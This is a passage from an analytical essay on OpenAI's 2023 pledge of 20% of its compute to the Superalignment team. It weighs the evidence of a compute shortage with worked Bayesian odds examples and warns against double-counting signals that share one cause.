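| Mostly in the last year | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 |

Kahn's finding rules out the first reading but not the other two. A team that received its full 5% under the second reading would also be far below 20%, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver under the third.

Delivering most of the promised compute in the last year would take up much less of OpenAI's total compute than it sounds. If the company's total tripled every year, it would have 2,700 units in the fourth year, and the 14 to 17 units still owed would be 0.5% to 0.6% of that. The researchers would also get most of their compute with little of the four years left to use the results.

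Some readers in 2023 thought the pledge also covered future compute. South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", while The Decoder wrote of "today's secured computing power". OpenAI wrote "to date", which supports The Decoder's reading. With compute tripling each year, a fifth of all compute over four years would be 800 units, or 40 times the total in the second and third rows.

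It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI opens the announcement by introducing the new team, then immediately promises the compute to "this effort". Further down, it dedicates the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says it expects many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise while giving the Superalignment team less than the whole 20%. But both passages are about AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI describes safety work on products such as ChatGPT as additional to that work.

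### What came out later

In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. In the letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, they asked whether the company would honour the 20% commitment. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute it actually devoted to safety research. Because they requested the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could answer yes without disclosing it.

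OpenAI replied that it was upholding its promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research "over multiple years", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also wrote that the commitment had always been for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. The 2023 announcement gives some support to the claim that the promise covered several teams, but much less to broadening it from superintelligence alignment to safety in general, which could let OpenAI count its work on the safety of current products. The Superalignment team no longer existed when OpenAI sent the letter, so nobody could test the promise by asking its members what they had received.

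The only figure for how much compute the team received is second-hand. The daily.dev article *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. This is consistent with Kahn's account but warrants caution, because the summary omits both the figure's sources and the total it is a percentage of.

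If the 1% to 2% is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, it falls short of the first two rows of the table but matches the first year of the third. If it is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, it could also be consistent with the second row, because 5 units out of a total that had tripled to 300 would be 1.7%. So 1% to 2% would be far less than most people thought OpenAI had promised, but it would not by itself prove a breach.

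Several former insiders testified under oath in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in April and May 2026. Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. ABC News reported that the judge told the lawyers early on that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The reported testimony was mostly about honesty and control. Altman said that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

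Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company was very research-focused when she joined and had become "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. This supports Leike's complaint about priorities. But she worked on a different team, and her remark doesn't show how many chips Superalignment had.

Sutskever's testimony is most useful for interpreting his friendly farewell message of May 2024. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. He had compiled a 52-page document about that conduct. Anyone who took the farewell as a sign that the team's leader was satisfied would have been badly wrong.

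### What an outsider could see by 30 April 2024

None of this was public at the end of April 2024. What outsiders could see then was mostly encouraging.

OpenAI advertised for research engineers and research scientists and encouraged machine-learning experts with no background in alignment to apply. Leike said at the team's launch that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined it. The new team's initial staff were therefore largely transfers, and counting them as new investment would have overestimated the growth in safety staff.

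The team also gave millions of dollars to outside researchers and published its work. In December 2023 it released a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, as a small-scale version of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The grants were real spending on safety, but a company can fund outside research while its own researchers lack compute. The paper shows that the team had enough compute for those experiments, but outsiders can't count the ones it couldn't run.

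The bad signs were about people. After the attempt to remove Altman, Fortune (2023) cited a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm to the public. Sutskever then disappeared from view. Some reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources later denied this. Kahn also counted at least six other safety staff who had left various teams in the months before his article, though some may have left after April. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left came only in August.

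| Signal by 30 April 2024 | How it looked | Could it have revealed a compute shortage? |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% pledge | Healthy | No, because OpenAI never reported what the team used |
| Recruitment | Healthy | No |
| Grants to outside researchers | Healthy | No |
| The December 2023 paper | Healthy | Barely, because it shows only the experiments that went ahead |
| Sutskever's break with Altman and disappearance | Bad | Indirectly, if one knew that he secured the team's compute |
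| Exits of other safety staff | Bad | Only if they had described the shortage |
| Press reports about the team's compute | Apparently none | Yes |

The only signal that could have revealed the shortage directly was missing, but its absence was weak evidence that there was no shortage. The people who knew about the refused requests had reason to fear losing their jobs or equity if they talked, and even in May, Kahn's sources gave those reasons for staying anonymous.

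The reorganisation may also have already begun. OpenAI said on 17 May that it had begun integrating the team's work into its other research "weeks ago", Axios reported. If that meant three weeks or more, the integration had started by the end of April.

### One event, counted three times

Suppose an observer notices three warning signs about a safety team. A senior researcher leaves, newspapers report the exit, and the team later publishes fewer papers. The observer begins with a 20% suspicion that the company has cut the team's resources, which is odds of 0.25, and decides that each sign is twice as likely after a cut as without one. All the ratios from here on are invented. If the three signs were independent, the calculation would be:

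0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, a probability of 67%

But they aren't independent. Newspapers report the exit of a well-known researcher whether or not the company has made a cut, so once the observer knows about the exit, the coverage adds nothing. The papers may also fall simply because the person who led the projects has gone. In that case all three signs come from one event, and together they deserve only the ratio of 2 that belongs to the exit:

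0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a probability of 33%

The observer who multiplied three times now thinks a cut is likely, although the evidence leaves it less likely than not.

The general rule is to give each new sign the ratio it has once the earlier ones are known:

combined ratio = ratio for the exit × ratio for the coverage, given the exit × ratio for the drop in papers, given both

The same method works for signs that overlap only partly. If papers fall after such an exit at 60% of labs that have cut the team's resources and at 40% of those that haven't, the drop has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3, and the probability is 43%. A drop much larger than one person's absence could explain would deserve a higher ratio.

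If the missing papers were all projects that the departed researcher led, the drop in publications probably would not have happened without the departure. If people who had never worked with that researcher also stopped publishing, the drop is closer to independent evidence.

Several warnings in the Superalignment case may also share one cause. The conflict of November 2023 removed Sutskever from the team's work, started months of speculation about him and may have contributed to some of the other safety exits. If it did, an observer who listed these as three separate warnings would have counted the conflict three times. If five of Kahn's sources are right, the conflict may also have caused the worsening shortage. That would make the conflict relevant evidence, but counting its consequences separately would still overstate that evidence.

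### What the signals added up to

Encouraging signals can overlap as well. OpenAI's pledge, recruitment, grants and December paper all followed from the decision to launch the team. If an observer treated the four as independent and thought each was half as likely at a company that was withholding compute, the odds would fall from 0.25 to about 0.016, a probability of 1.5%. If the observer thought the four together were half as likely at such a company, the odds would fall only to 0.125, a probability of 11%.

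The observer then accounts for the bad signals. Sutskever's break with Altman might have a ratio of 2. The other exits might have a ratio of 1.5, reduced because some may have resulted from the same conflict.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of a compute shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting suspicion | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Launch, recruitment, grants and paper | 0.5 | 0.125 | 11% |
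| Sutskever's break with Altman | 2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Exits of other safety staff | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Leike's complaint, 17 May | 10 | 3.75 | 79% |
| Kahn's report, 21 May | 4 | 15 | 94% |

On 30 April the observer's estimate would have been 27%, close to where it started. If they had counted the encouraging signals four times, it would have been between 4% and 5%, which is confidently wrong if Kahn's sources are right.

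Leike's complaint gets a ratio of 10 because a team leader would rarely make a false public claim about compute when colleagues could contradict it. That ratio would be right if, for example, leaders of 20% of teams that were short of compute said so in public, and leaders of 2% of other teams made the same claim. Kahn's report gets a lower ratio because similar accounts from people close to the team were less surprising after Leike's complaint. It still deserves substantial weight because it added the refused requests, the people who refused them and a comparison with the pledge.

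The 94% is the probability that the team was short of compute, not that dissolving it was a mistake. Holmes considered the case for moving the researchers into OpenAI's broader research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered" in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. If the old team lost every dispute over compute, its members might have done better inside a larger group. Nobody outside OpenAI has published how much compute they had after the move.

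### One notorious case

Superalignment is famous because it ended badly, so it can't show how often such signals correctly indicate a compute shortage. At a probability of 27%, about 3 out of every 11 teams with the same visible record would be short of compute. If only those 3 become well known, someone who studies well-known cases will find that the signals preceded a shortage every time, and will miss the 8 teams that lost a leader but kept their compute and continued working.

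Hindsight also affects the ratios. A ratio of 2 for Sutskever's break with Altman is easier to justify after reading that he had been the team's main advocate for compute. In January 2024, an observer could reasonably have expected OpenAI, embarrassed by the episode, to take special care to keep its best-known safety promise. That expectation would have put the ratio near 1 and the probability on 30 April at about 16%.

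The inside accounts have their own bias because they come mostly from people who worked on the team or sympathised with it. Nobody who allocated the chips has publicly explained the refusals. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the team's quarterly budgets and flex requests for 2023 and 2024, alongside those of its other research teams.
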